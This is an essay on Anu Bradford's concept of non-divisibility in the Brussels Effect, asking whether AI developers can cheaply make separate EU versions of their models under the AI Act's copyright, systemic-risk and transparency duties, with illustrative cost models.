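# Non-divisibility in the Brussels Effect, and whether AI models can be split by market

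## What Bradford means by non-divisibility

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules to business outside Europe without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) argued that the EU exports its regulations without needing international institutions or the cooperation of other states, and she developed the argument in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect: How the European Union Rules the World*. Her explanation relies on a condition she calls non-divisibility. A firm's production or conduct is non-divisible when the firm finds it unlawful, impractical or uneconomic to follow different standards in different markets.

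Non-divisibility matters for artificial intelligence because the EU adopted a broad AI law, the AI Act, in 2024. A company selling AI in Europe and elsewhere might be able to train a separate model for Europe, or keep one model and vary the product built on it. If it can do neither, it can still choose not to sell in Europe. The Act's effect on AI outside Europe depends largely on which of these options companies have and how much each one costs.

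When the EU adopts a rule stricter than those elsewhere, a manufacturer with customers in many countries can leave the European market, make a European version, or change the product everywhere. Bradford thinks few global companies can afford to leave, given the size and wealth of the market. The choice is then usually between one standard and several, and Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* (2013), a summary of her article, reports that in most cases companies settle on the EU's. A firm that makes a separate version for Europe, which the later literature calls differentiation, is only obeying local law. The Brussels Effect begins when a firm also sells the compliant version to customers whom EU law does not protect.

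Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels Effect, in which firms change what they do abroad while foreign law stays the same. The de jure Brussels Effect is the adoption of EU-style laws by foreign governments. The first can lead to the second. A firm that already meets EU rules everywhere has a reason to lobby its home government for the same rules, because its purely domestic competitors still follow the cheaper standard. Governments also copy EU law for their own reasons. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about the book, Bradford (2021) pointed out that EU rules are detailed and exist in many languages, which makes them convenient templates for countries with smaller administrations. Non-divisibility bears directly only on the de facto effect, because a parliament can copy an EU law whether or not companies find it hard to run two production lines.

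### The five conditions

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, a shorter version of the 2012 article, sets out five conditions, and all of them have to hold.

The regulator's market must be large enough that access to it is worth more to a foreign firm than the cost of adjusting to its rules. Even for the EU, whether this holds varies by industry. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so they could ignore an EU directive on recyclable parts and heavy metals in vehicles, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers with a strong European presence adjusted to it.

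The regulator also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the authority to punish or exclude firms that break them. It has to prefer strict rules too, because a firm that wants a single standard to satisfy every jurisdiction has to pick the most demanding one.

The rules must apply to inelastic targets, meaning things that cannot move away. European consumers mostly stay in Europe, so a company that wants to sell to them has to meet European product rules. Capital is more mobile. Bradford gives the example of a tax on financial transactions, which could send trading to financial centres outside the EU.

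Non-divisibility is the last of Bradford's five conditions. The other four are enough to make a foreign firm comply within Europe, but they do not determine what it does elsewhere. In the 2021 interview, Bradford says that non-divisibility explains the most in the theory, since it shows why companies follow one set of rules globally in some circumstances and take advantage of different regimes in others. Her own cases support this fairly well. The same institutions, backed by the same market, regulate both the chemicals in consumer goods and the exhaust of cars. Large chemical companies changed their production worldwide, whereas car manufacturers fit different technology for different regions. Market size and strictness do not easily explain that difference, but the cost of running two versions might. Patrin (2021) interprets the book's case studies the same way in the review *Anu Bradford,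 The Brussels Effect*, saying that non-divisibility is often what separates the fields where the effect appears from those where it does not.

### Legal, technical and economic barriers to splitting

The older literature grew out of the "California Effect", the political scientist David Vogel's term for the way California's strict standards spread to other US states. It covered only economies of scale as an obstacle to making several versions of a product. Bradford adds legal and technical obstacles.

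Bradford's standard example of legal non-divisibility is the merger of global companies. In 2001 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, prohibited General Electric's $42 billion acquisition of Honeywell. Both companies were American, and the US Justice Department had already cleared the deal on condition that they sell some businesses. But two companies cannot be merged in the United States and separate in Europe, so the strictest competition authority decides for the whole world. This is her clearest case, because the companies cannot choose to comply only in Europe, but it is a narrow one. She also mentions the fines and conduct remedies that the EU imposed on Microsoft and Intel. A company can often change its conduct in one market only, so those cases need a further reason for uniformity.

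Technical non-divisibility is the difficulty of separating a product or service by market for technological reasons. Bradford's main example is data privacy. In *Exporting Standards* she describes Google as unable to isolate its European data collection from the rest, and so obliged to run its global operations to the European standard. By 2021 she was using the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and its principle of "privacy by design", which requires companies to build data protection into a product while they are designing it. If the safeguards are part of the architecture (what the software collects, where it stores the data, who can reach it), a laxer version for other countries requires a second design. Bradford concludes that companies increasingly design to one standard, with the EU determining the default settings. Her point about architecture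 is persuasive, but default settings are among the easier things to vary by country. Studies of how websites responded to EU privacy law give a more direct test of what companies did.

Her other technical case is the EU's emissions trading scheme as it stood when she wrote. An airline had to hold permits for all the emissions from any flight that took off or landed in Europe. On a flight from San Francisco to London, only 9 percent of the emissions occurred in EU airspace, but the airline also needed permits for the 29 percent over the United States, the 37 percent over Canada and the 25 percent over the high seas. The flight was indivisible partly because the EU had drafted the scheme to count all of it, so the wording of a law can itself make conduct harder to divide. The indivisible unit was the single flight, so an airline's route from Chicago to Dallas stayed outside the scheme no matter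 how many of its other aircraft landed in London.

Bradford concedes that technical and economic obstacles can be hard to tell apart. An airline could land on an Atlantic island to shorten the leg that counted. The flight would then take longer and sell for less, so the obstacle that had looked technical would be economic.

Economic non-divisibility means that a firm could make two versions but finds the second too expensive. Bradford's leading example is REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which applies to every company that wants to sell in the EU. Dow Chemical announced that everything it produced would comply, wherever it was sold. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 percent of its production. A single process saves the cost of tailoring production to each regulator. Non-divisibility can still be partial,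 since Estée Lauder apparently found it worthwhile to treat the other 5 percent differently despite strong reasons for uniformity.

A second version of a product brings compliance costs as well as production costs. When Britain left the EU, its government created a national safety marking to replace the European CE mark, but then had to keep accepting the CE mark for most products. In *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets, the EU will only have itself to blame*, the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, attributes this largely to firms' lack of interest in a separate conformity assessment. The extra paperwork was enough to put companies off even though the goods could have been physically identical.

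Genetically modified crops show how such costs build up. An American farmer who grows modified crops for the home market and unmodified ones for Europe has to keep the two apart from the seed onward, and so does everyone who handles the crops afterwards. Farmers have to separate the growing areas and stop pollen drifting between them. Producers and distributors need separate equipment, storage and shipping containers, as well as a system for tracing the produce from farm to consumer. Bradford reports that some farmers have given up on separation and grow only varieties that the EU has approved, wherever they mean to sell them. Others evidently found the separation worth paying for, or did not need the European market.

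### Where production divides

*Exporting Standards* also lists cases in which splitting is cheap and EU rules stay in Europe. Besides the carmakers, it cites film distributors, who put region codes on DVDs so that they could set release dates, content and prices by region. Labour rules are the clearest example. A multinational has to give its European staff the working hours, holidays and pensions that European law requires, but this doesn't make it harder to offer less in another country. A single global minimum wage would bring few economies of scale. Bradford adds that this changes if economies of scale push the firm to concentrate production in one place.

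Food is a mixed case. According to Patrin, the book finds that consumers' tastes differ so much between countries that companies often tailor food products to each market anyway, so they gain little by extending the European safety standard. Genetically modified crops are the exception. A firm that already makes several versions for commercial reasons has paid much of the cost of dividing its products before any regulation applies.

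Divisibility can also change with technology. Bradford said in 2014 that internet companies that could not yet separate their European searches might learn to, and that strict rules gave them a reason to try. A 2020 review of her book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that firms were already gaining the means to segment their products. It cited geo-blocking, which lets a website withhold content from European visitors only, seeds engineered so that modified crops cannot spread into neighbouring fields, and 3D printing, which makes small, customised production runs easier. The review presents these as trends and gives no figures for how many firms use them. Its argument about the direction of change is still reasonable, and it fits Bradford's account, in which the Brussels Effect should weaken as splitting products becomes cheaper.

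### Reputation, and what changed between the article and the book

Some firms could afford to split their products but choose not to. *Exporting Standards* gives this one sentence, on the value of a uniform global brand. Bradford discusses it at more length in the 2021 interview. A company can win customers by associating itself with high standards, much as it can reassure investors by listing its shares on a stock exchange with demanding disclosure rules. Selling a second version may also harm the company too much, because it would suggest that the company takes less care of customers elsewhere than of Europeans.

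This is the most noticeable change in the theory between the article and her account of the book. Otherwise, Patrin judges that the 2012 article had already developed the core of the theory well, and that the book mostly adds evidence and an assessment of later events. The reputational motive fits poorly with the article's argument that the most stringent regulator wins more or less automatically. In the interview, Bradford observes that technology companies do not adopt China's rules on online speech worldwide, although these are stricter than Europe's, because the companies want to be associated with European values. If so, the standard a firm takes abroad depends on whether customers in other countries admire the rule, as well as on how strict it is.

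### A property of the product, or a name for the decision?

Bradford's wording leaves some doubt about whether non-divisibility is a fact about a firm's circumstances or the firm's judgment of its own interests. One definition in *Exporting Standards* is that separate standards are "not legally or technically feasible, or economically viable". That describes the firm's circumstances, which an observer could in principle check before the firm acted. A few pages later, Bradford writes that EU standards become global when the benefits of adopting one standard exceed the benefits of using laxer ones where they exist, and she treats non-divisibility as another way of saying this. The interview puts more weight on the firm's judgment, describing the effect as emerging where companies "conclude that it is in their interest" to keep production uniform.

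If non-divisibility is taken in this last sense, the explanation can be circular. Dow's non-divisible production is meant to explain why it applied REACH worldwide, but the evidence for non-divisibility is that Dow did so. Such a theory would fit any outcome, because if Dow had made a separate European range, we would conclude that its production was divisible.

Bradford describes non-divisibility as largely exogenous, meaning that technology and corporate business practices determine it, rather than governments. But firms choose their own business practices, so non-divisibility can be partly a company's choice even when regulators don't control it.

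The objection does not weaken the merger example, since anyone could have said before the Commission ruled that General Electric and Honeywell could not combine in one country only. It has some force against the technical cases, where "cannot" may mean "would rather not pay to". It is strongest against arguments from reputation, because an observer can attribute almost any uniform policy to brand image once the company has adopted it.

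The best reply is that an analyst can estimate beforehand what a second version would cost to build and maintain, compare that with what the firm would lose by selling the strict version everywhere, and predict what the firm will do. That prediction can turn out wrong. For the American farmer, the costs of separation would include extra storage, separate containers and land left empty to stop pollen drift. If separation turned out to be cheap and farmers still converged on EU-approved crops, non-divisibility would not be the reason. While the EU's AI rules were still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) took this forward-looking approach in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asking how the rules might spread.

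I think this saves the concept but makes it less tidy, because whether a product is divisible now depends on the particular rule and on when the firm learns of it.

A company that learns of a rule early can design its product so that the regulated part is easy to separate, but if it learns late, that part may already be built into everything it sells. Estimates of divisibility also rely on figures that firms know better than outsiders do. Most of Bradford's evidence is what companies announced or did after a rule was in place, which shows that they made one version for all markets but much less about how close the decision was.

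## Cost models: when one AI product for all markets is cheaper than two

Siegmann and Anderljung treat non-divisibility as a comparison between the profit from selling one product in all markets and the profit from selling two. Splitting a product can be cheap or expensive, and the more profitable choice can change as a firm's sales grow. Their forecasts concern the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, but the comparison would work for any rule.

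A firm facing a new EU rule first decides whether to keep selling in Europe. This depends on how much it earns there and how much of those earnings the rule would cost it. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate the EU's share of world AI spending at 5 to 20 percent. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add 6 to 10 percent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, meaning one used for a purpose the law treats as sensitive, such as hiring. A study for the Commission estimated an increase of up to 17 percent.

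If the firm stays in the EU market, it decides whether to sell its EU-compliant version elsewhere too. In practice, it decides whether to stay and where to sell that version at the same time, and each decision affects the other. A firm that would leave the EU rather than apply the rules worldwide may stay if it can make a separate EU version.

The firm sells one version everywhere when

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F₂ − D

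All of these amounts concern business outside the EU. R₁ is the revenue from the compliant version, and R₂ is what the firm would earn from a non-compliant one. V₁ and V₂ are the two versions' variable compliance costs, which rise with the number of customers. F₂ is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with the second version, and D is the duplication cost of building and maintaining two versions. The fixed cost of complying with EU law appears on neither side, because a firm that stays in Europe pays it either way.

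R₁ will be lower than R₂ if compliance makes the product more expensive or removes something customers want. Outside Europe, the compliant version competes with products that ignore the EU's rules, so customers can easily switch. Siegmann and Anderljung think this matters less when a few large companies dominate, since they can all adopt the stricter standard together. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, doubts that AI will be as concentrated as the rest of the internet economy. If it isn't, the loss of revenue could be larger. But R₁ can also be higher than R₂. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand, for example, treat the EU's CE mark as a sign of quality. The reputational benefit in Bradford's argument also counts as revenue in R₁.

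Variable compliance costs are easy to underestimate for software because it costs little to distribute. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report that Siegmann and Anderljung cite. The number of moderators a company needs grows with its users unless it can automate the work. Rules requiring human oversight of an AI system could have a similar effect. A quality management system is closer to a fixed cost. The study for the Commission estimated that one costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, so a company that has built one for Europe may find it cheap to use everywhere.

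The formula has no F₁ because it assumes that a product meeting EU rules also meets everyone else's. This simplification is reasonable while the EU is the strictest regulator, but it fails if another country requires something that EU law forbids.

### Early and late forks

The duplication cost depends mostly on the stage of development at which the two versions separate, which Siegmann and Anderljung call the fork. A developer designs a system, collects or generates data, and trains a model on it. It may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular use. After testing the model, the developer gives customers access through an interface, often with a filter that blocks some outputs. The developer has to duplicate everything that comes after the fork. Separating the versions at data collection requires a second dataset, a second training run, and more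 fine-tuning and testing, all of which the versions can share if they separate at the interface.

The draft Act's data rules could have required an early fork. Data for high-risk systems would have had to be representative, so a developer whose existing data fell short might have needed to collect more and retrain. A rule that a system must cope with unfamiliar conditions could also require new data or a different training method.

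Tesla's Autopilot is an example of a late fork. When rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to limit what Autopilot could do in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot is even easier to confine to Europe, since the company only has to add a line of text for European visitors.

Early forks also lose economies of scale. Once a developer has trained a large model, serving another customer costs comparatively little, and data from more users can improve the product. Training two separate models splits those customers and their data.

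The wording of a rule does not always determine at what stage of development a product must split into separate versions for different markets. A developer might reduce bias by changing the training data or by fine-tuning a finished model, and fine-tuning is much cheaper if regulators accept it. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung considered it largely an empirical question how far fine-tuning and filters could make a general model comply with the rules.

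Two further costs depend on how the firm sells. A firm with two versions must identify its EU customers by checking internet addresses, asking people where they are, or offering the European version through European app stores. This costs more if regulators punish mistakes heavily, because the check must then be more accurate. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a good-faith effort to be enough and the cost to be low and mostly fixed. The firm may also have to document the second version separately, since it can reuse less of the paperwork it prepared for Europe.

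Firms that already sell different versions by region, like the food companies in Bradford's book, can respond to a new European rule by upgrading only the European version. Laws can also force firms to split by region. China, India and Indonesia require companies to keep or process certain data inside the country. The draft AI Act asked for data that reflected the geographical setting in which a high-risk system would operate. If regulators had read this as requiring training on European data alone, developers would have had to make a separate European model, which would have weakened the Brussels Effect. If fine-tuning on European data had been enough, the Brussels Effect would have weakened less.

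### An invented example

In an invented example, an AI company earns $10 billion outside the EU while a model is on sale. Selling the EU-compliant version there would lose 1 percent of that revenue, or $100 million, and add $20 million in variable compliance costs. Other countries impose no compliance costs. Selling one version everywhere therefore costs $120 million, and splitting pays only if duplication costs less than that.

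The company is better off with one version if the rule requires a second training run costing $500 million, and with two versions if it requires a $1 million change to the interface. The next case multiplies the non-EU revenue and the variable cost by ten.

| | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Non-EU revenue | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Revenue lost with one version (1%) | $100 million | $1 billion |
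| Added variable compliance cost | $20 million | $200 million |
| Splitting pays if duplication costs less than | $1​20 million | $1.2 billion |
| Retraining at $500 million | One version | Two versions |
| Interface change at $1 million | Two versions | Two versions |

The larger company would gain $700 million by training a second model, because the training run costs the same however many people use the result. So a high training cost makes a model non-divisible only when it is high compared with what the company would lose by selling the European version to everyone else. Siegmann and Anderljung note more generally that a bigger market outside the EU lets a firm absorb the fixed cost of duplication.

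The result depends heavily on the 1 percent figure, which outsiders are least likely to know. If the larger company lost only 0.1 percent of its revenue, selling one version would cost it $300 million, and retraining would cost more than it saved. If the compliant version lost no revenue and added no variable cost, even the $1 million interface change would be a waste of money. A company that replaces its models every few months also has less revenue to set against each retraining, and Siegmann and Anderljung expect firms that replace products quickly to be more likely to sell one version.

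### Training costs since 2022

The example's revenue is realistic for an AI developer. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

Training has become much more expensive since Siegmann and Anderljung wrote. They cited an estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI and has data to July 2026. An earlier Epoch AI study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. On its own, the rise in training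 costs makes early forks harder to afford.

A second version need not cost as much as the first, however. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to final training runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch argues that a competitor who learns what works can copy a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. A company making a second version of its own model is in an even better position, since it already knows what worked. It would have to repeat some experiments if the European version used very different data, but retraining should usually cost closer to the price of the final run than to the whole research budget.

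Developers now routinely fork models late in development. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), describe how companies save money by retraining only part of a general model to adapt it. Customers can order fine-tuned versions of models such as GPT-4, and tens of thousands of companies build models this way. This partly answers the question that was open in 2022, because a developer can often try to meet a rule about a model's behavior without changing the original training.

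Lancieri and colleagues warn that optimizing a model for one specific task nearly always makes it worse at general ones, so fine-tuning a European version could reduce its quality. Fine-tuning also cannot change which data the developer originally used, so it does not help the developer comply with a rule about that data. They also point out that building a dataset is a continuing expense because language keeps changing. A developer that forks at data collection would pay for two datasets for as long as it kept both versions up to date.

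### Conveyor belts and connected platforms

In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler, a Brookings fellow, was more sceptical that firms would apply the EU's rules worldwide. He accepted Bradford's reasoning for AI inside physical products such as medical devices and industrial machinery, because a manufacturer that varies its product needs another conveyor belt, with its own testing and safety processes. Code is much easier to change than a production line. A shorter version of the argument, Brookings' *The limited global impact of the EU AI Act*, says that companies may need a separate development process for Europe, but that this is much easier than building a second conveyor belt.

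Hiring software is Engler's best example. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Policy Debate* (2022), a November discussion with Anderljung, he explained that many of these companies build a separate model for each job posting. The models already differ by employer, and may differ by language and local hiring law, so following the EU's rules only for the European ones adds little cost. He expected such companies to keep activity logs everywhere, because a logging system is easy to reuse once it exists, but to avoid paying for human oversight where no law required it. In the formula, logging is a fixed cost and oversight is a variable cost.

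Engler made an exception for connected platforms. LinkedIn's systems for placing job advertisements and recommending candidates learn from users' interactions worldwide. A European model would be hard to separate from the rest, so he expected changes made for the EU to apply more or less to the whole site. He was less sure about software that multinational companies use to manage their staff. The vendor might follow EU rules everywhere so that clients could use one product in all their offices, or it might charge more for use in Europe.

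Anderljung largely agreed with Engler, and suggested in the debate that they might differ only in how they summarised their views. Both expected a Brussels Effect for medical devices and other regulated products, and both thought the answer for Uber depended on whether it used one algorithm to assign rides or many local ones. Anderljung distinguished between retraining a model from scratch and changing the filter on its outputs, which is the same distinction as between early and late forks. Engler adds the questions of how many models a company already has and whether its users are connected to each other.

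Neither of Engler's two arguments fits a large general-purpose model very well. A hiring company that already makes hundreds of small models can easily make one more, but flexible code does not remove the capital cost of a second training run, which is hundreds of millions of dollars. The conveyor-belt argument is stronger for the filters, interface and other software around the model. The LinkedIn exception doesn't carry over easily either. A candidate on LinkedIn is worth more to employers if the recruiters and other candidates are on the same site, but a person can use a chatbot without sharing a version with users in another country. Lancieri and colleagues similarly observe that people's use of AI systems depends much less on other users than their use of social media does. The developer may still want everyone's data for training, but that is a weaker reason to keep one product.

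The clearest disagreement is over chatbot disclosure. Engler expected websites to adopt it worldwide, because adding a notice is trivial and a separate chatbot for Europeans would not be worth the trouble. He thought smartphone apps might differ, because many companies already make them country by country. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a company could just as easily show the notice only to European visitors, and that the outcome would depend on whether customers elsewhere valued it. Forecasting is hard here because, under the formula, a small effect on revenue can decide the outcome when compliance and duplication both cost almost nothing.

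Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts for other uses follow from the costs. They thought a worldwide effect was likely for medical devices, because makers tend to sell one product globally and repeating safety studies would be expensive. They thought it was plausible for systems that manage workers, and unlikely for credit scoring and most government uses, where suppliers are already regional. They considered the requirements for documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity reasonably likely to spread, because a developer can reuse most of the work.

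The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, so their answer for these models depended on whether lawmakers added some and whether compliance would require changes to the initial training. They also thought EU requirements could reach developers through contracts. A company using a language model to summarise job applicants' answers might need the model's developer to meet some of the requirements, and would pay for it. Once the Act was final, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) examined the Act's rules for general-purpose models and expected large American companies to stay in the EU and broadly comply at home as well.

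### When other governments have rules of their own

These forecasts mostly treat the EU as the only government that acts. Lancieri and colleagues include other governments by using game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In the first step of their model, a government regulates conduct on its own territory. In the second, companies comply, withdraw, or move the regulated activity to a country with lighter rules while still serving the same customers. Google took the last option with Google Books by scanning books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and showing the results in Europe. In the third step, the government either tolerates the move or extends its law to conduct abroad.

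A second version of the game lets companies influence foreign governments and lets governments compete for an advantage in the technology. The outcome depends on how much scale matters to companies and how far apart the governments' preferences are. If scale matters little and preferences are close, local rules coexist. If scale matters and governments can resolve their differences, they harmonise their rules. A Brussels Effect occurs when scale matters and other governments don't mind much which rules apply. For example, Apple moved the iPhone to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it in Europe, and no other country cared enough about the old connector to object. If governments insist on their own rules however much scale companies lose, the market fragments.

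For AI, Lancieri and colleagues predict fragmentation with occasional cooperation. The prediction assumes that governments regard leadership in AI as vital to national security and will accept worse or more expensive models to get it. It also assumes that losing scale makes products worse or more expensive. Their analysis is a chain of reasoning without numerical payoffs, so it can show how fragmentation would come about but not how strong governments' preferences have to be. They call the four outcomes stylised and expect real regimes to mix them.

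How strictly the EU regulates may depend on the same competition. *AI regulatory strategies for digital sovereignty*, another game-theoretic paper, finds that strict rules are rational for the EU only if they burden foreign firms disproportionately and those firms have a significant but not overwhelming technological lead.

If other countries' laws differ from the EU's only by requiring less, a company can still sell the European version everywhere, and its choice still depends on whether one version costs less than two. If their rules contradict the EU's, no single version can satisfy them all, and the company has to split its product or give up a market, even when duplication is expensive. It could still use the same trained model in each version if the rules conflicted only on what the model may say to users, but not if one country required training data that another prohibited.

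## The AI Act's text: which duties reach the model itself

The final AI Act has a chapter of rules for general-purpose models. Some of these rules apply to training, the most expensive stage at which to make a second version. Other duties concern only the product built on a model, or how people in Europe use it.

The Act binds providers, the companies that develop a model or system and put it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law as amended in July 2026, defines "placing on the market" as first making a model or system available on the Union market. A model that its developer sells only in the United States and Japan is therefore outside the Act, even if the same company sells a different one in Europe. The scope is wider for AI systems, the products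 built on models, because the Act also covers foreign companies that supply or use a system when people in the EU use its output.

| Duty | What it attaches to | Can a firm comply for Europe alone? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | Data collection and training | Only with a second training run, if recital 106 holds | August 2025 |
| Training-data summary (Article 53) | A public document about the model | Yes, but anyone can read it | August 2025 |
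| Risk evaluation and mitigation (Article 55) | The model, from training onward | Partly | August 2025 |
| Disclosure and marking (Article 50) | The system and its output | Yes for notices, less easily for marks | August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements (including Article 10) | The system and the data behind it | Usually | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | Sale and use in Europe | Yes | February 2025; one from December 2026 |

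### Copyright and the training run

*Article 53*, in the amended text on the European Commission's website, requires the provider of any general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties, unless the model is among the most capable, but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

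The duty to inform other companies puts into law part of what Siegmann and Anderljung expected contracts to do. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can now expect to receive the information it needs to meet its own obligations.

A company has to write these documents only for models it sells in Europe, and writing them doesn't require changing the model. But the training-data summary is public, so an American author can read it too, even if the Act has no other effect outside Europe.

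The copyright policy goes further because it affects how a company gathers data. EU law allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, unless the rights holder has opted out. For material on the open web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Article 53 requires a provider's policy to identify and respect these opt-outs. A developer that ignores opt-outs while collecting data cannot fix that later with fine-tuning or a filter.

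Recital 106 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble, extends this to training outside Europe. Any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

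If the recital is good law, a company with a single model has to respect European opt-outs in the training run that serves all its customers. This is close to Bradford's legal non-divisibility but weaker than her merger example, because an AI company may lawfully train one model without the opted-out works for Europe and another with them for everyone else. The obstacle is the cost of the second training run, which the law's drafting turns into something close to a legal barrier, as the emissions scheme did by counting an airline's whole flight.

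Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, argues that the recital cannot do this. He is a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam. The think tank that published his paper received support from Meta and Google for the project, though he states that he worked independently. He first argues that recitals explain a law and cannot create duties. Article 53 itself mentions only EU copyright law and does not mention training abroad. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) also identifies this mismatch between the recital and the article.

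His second point is that copyright is territorial. Quintais takes an example from another legal scholar, Alexander Peukert, in which a company does all its data mining in Japan and then releases its model in Europe. A European rights holder sues because the company ignored an opt-out. It is uncertain whether a European court could hear the case. If it did, it would apply Japanese law to the training and would probably find no infringement. On this view, EU copyright law is itself territorially limited, so a policy to comply with it requires nothing of a company that trains in Japan.

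Defenders of the recital reply that it sets a condition for entering the market, much as REACH does for chemicals. In their view, a provider accepts the European standard in order to sell in Europe and faces a fine under the Act if it breaks the rule, so nobody has to apply European copyright law to conduct in Japan. Quintais agrees that a breach would lead to administrative penalties rather than an infringement claim, but he thinks it unreasonable to punish a company under a copyright rule that never applied to its training.

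Some scholars propose a compromise that limits the duty to websites hosted on servers in the EU. Quintais doubts this would work. Content delivery networks keep copies of web pages on servers in many countries, and the EU's Court of Justice has required a "definite and identifiable place" when a court bases its jurisdiction on a server's location.

The objection is convincing about the status of recitals but less so about the meaning of Article 53. The article names the European opt-out. If it covered only data mining inside the EU, a company could avoid the duty by mining elsewhere, and the level playing field would disappear. A court can use a recital to choose between two readings of an unclear article, and Article 53 is arguably unclear. However, the article requires a "policy", which Quintais notes could mean full compliance, reasonable efforts or little more than a formal document.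 Even a court that followed the recital might not require a model to be trained without any opted-out works.

Training a model abroad may not protect a company from ordinary copyright claims either. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* describes a non-final judgment for GEMA, the German music rights society. The court found that a model hosted on German servers infringes German copyright if it has memorised protected works, and that complying with the AI Act is no defence. The ruling gives developers a narrower reason to change their models than recital 106 does, because a company could respond by reducing memorisation or moving its servers, without respecting every opt-out.

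The Court of Justice is considering its first case on AI and copyright, *Like Company v Google Ireland*. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the court's Advocate General concluded in November 2026 that chatbots' real-time reuse of press articles may infringe publishers' rights. A ruling on that point would concern a chatbot's output, which a company can vary by country much more easily than training data.

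### Testing and securing the most capable models

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

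Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) make it difficult to confine these duties to a European version. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, from the start of that run through later fine-tuning and use. A company that fine-tunes one variant for Europe and another for the United States therefore still has one model under the guidelines.

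The provider must also estimate its computing needs before training begins. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. Safeguards do not take a model out of the class, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. So a strict filter for European users would not exempt the underlying model.

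The Act does not necessarily require a provider to give American customers the European safeguards. It is limited to the EU market, and it exempts research and development before a model is placed there. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission says that the guidelines are not legally binding but that it will follow them in enforcement.

Some of the work is hard to divide anyway. A company that tests whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon learns the answer for every market. Protecting only European servers against theft would do little, since a thief could copy the same model from a data centre in Texas. Refusals and output filters are easier to vary by country. But a filter applied only to European users would not stop someone abroad from using the model to attack a European hospital, and the Act defines systemic risk by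 its effects on the EU market, not by where the user is. The Commission could reasonably ask for safeguards that cover foreign users too, at least for dangers that cross borders.

Most relevant providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet these duties, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Signatories send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a Safety and Security Framework and a Model Report. Companies that have not signed must report how else they intend to comply. The submissions are confidential, so outsiders rely on the versions companies publish.

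Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all signed the Code, and their published safety frameworks tie safeguards to what a model can do, without reserving them for European releases. This is weak evidence for a Brussels Effect, because all three had published such frameworks by May 2024, before the Act entered into force. The Act's clearer additions are the notification, the reports to a regulator and the threat of fines. A company can accept all of these for the models it sells in Europe without promising anything to another government.

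### Duties on products and their use

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists requirements to label deepfakes and add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

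Marks are harder to confine to Europe than the chatbot notice. The Act's scope includes output that people use in the EU, and an image made in Canada can end up in a European advertisement. A provider can estimate where its user is but not where the file will go. Marking everything may be simpler, so the duty favours a uniform product. A developer can often add the mark after the model has produced the image, without changing the model's training.

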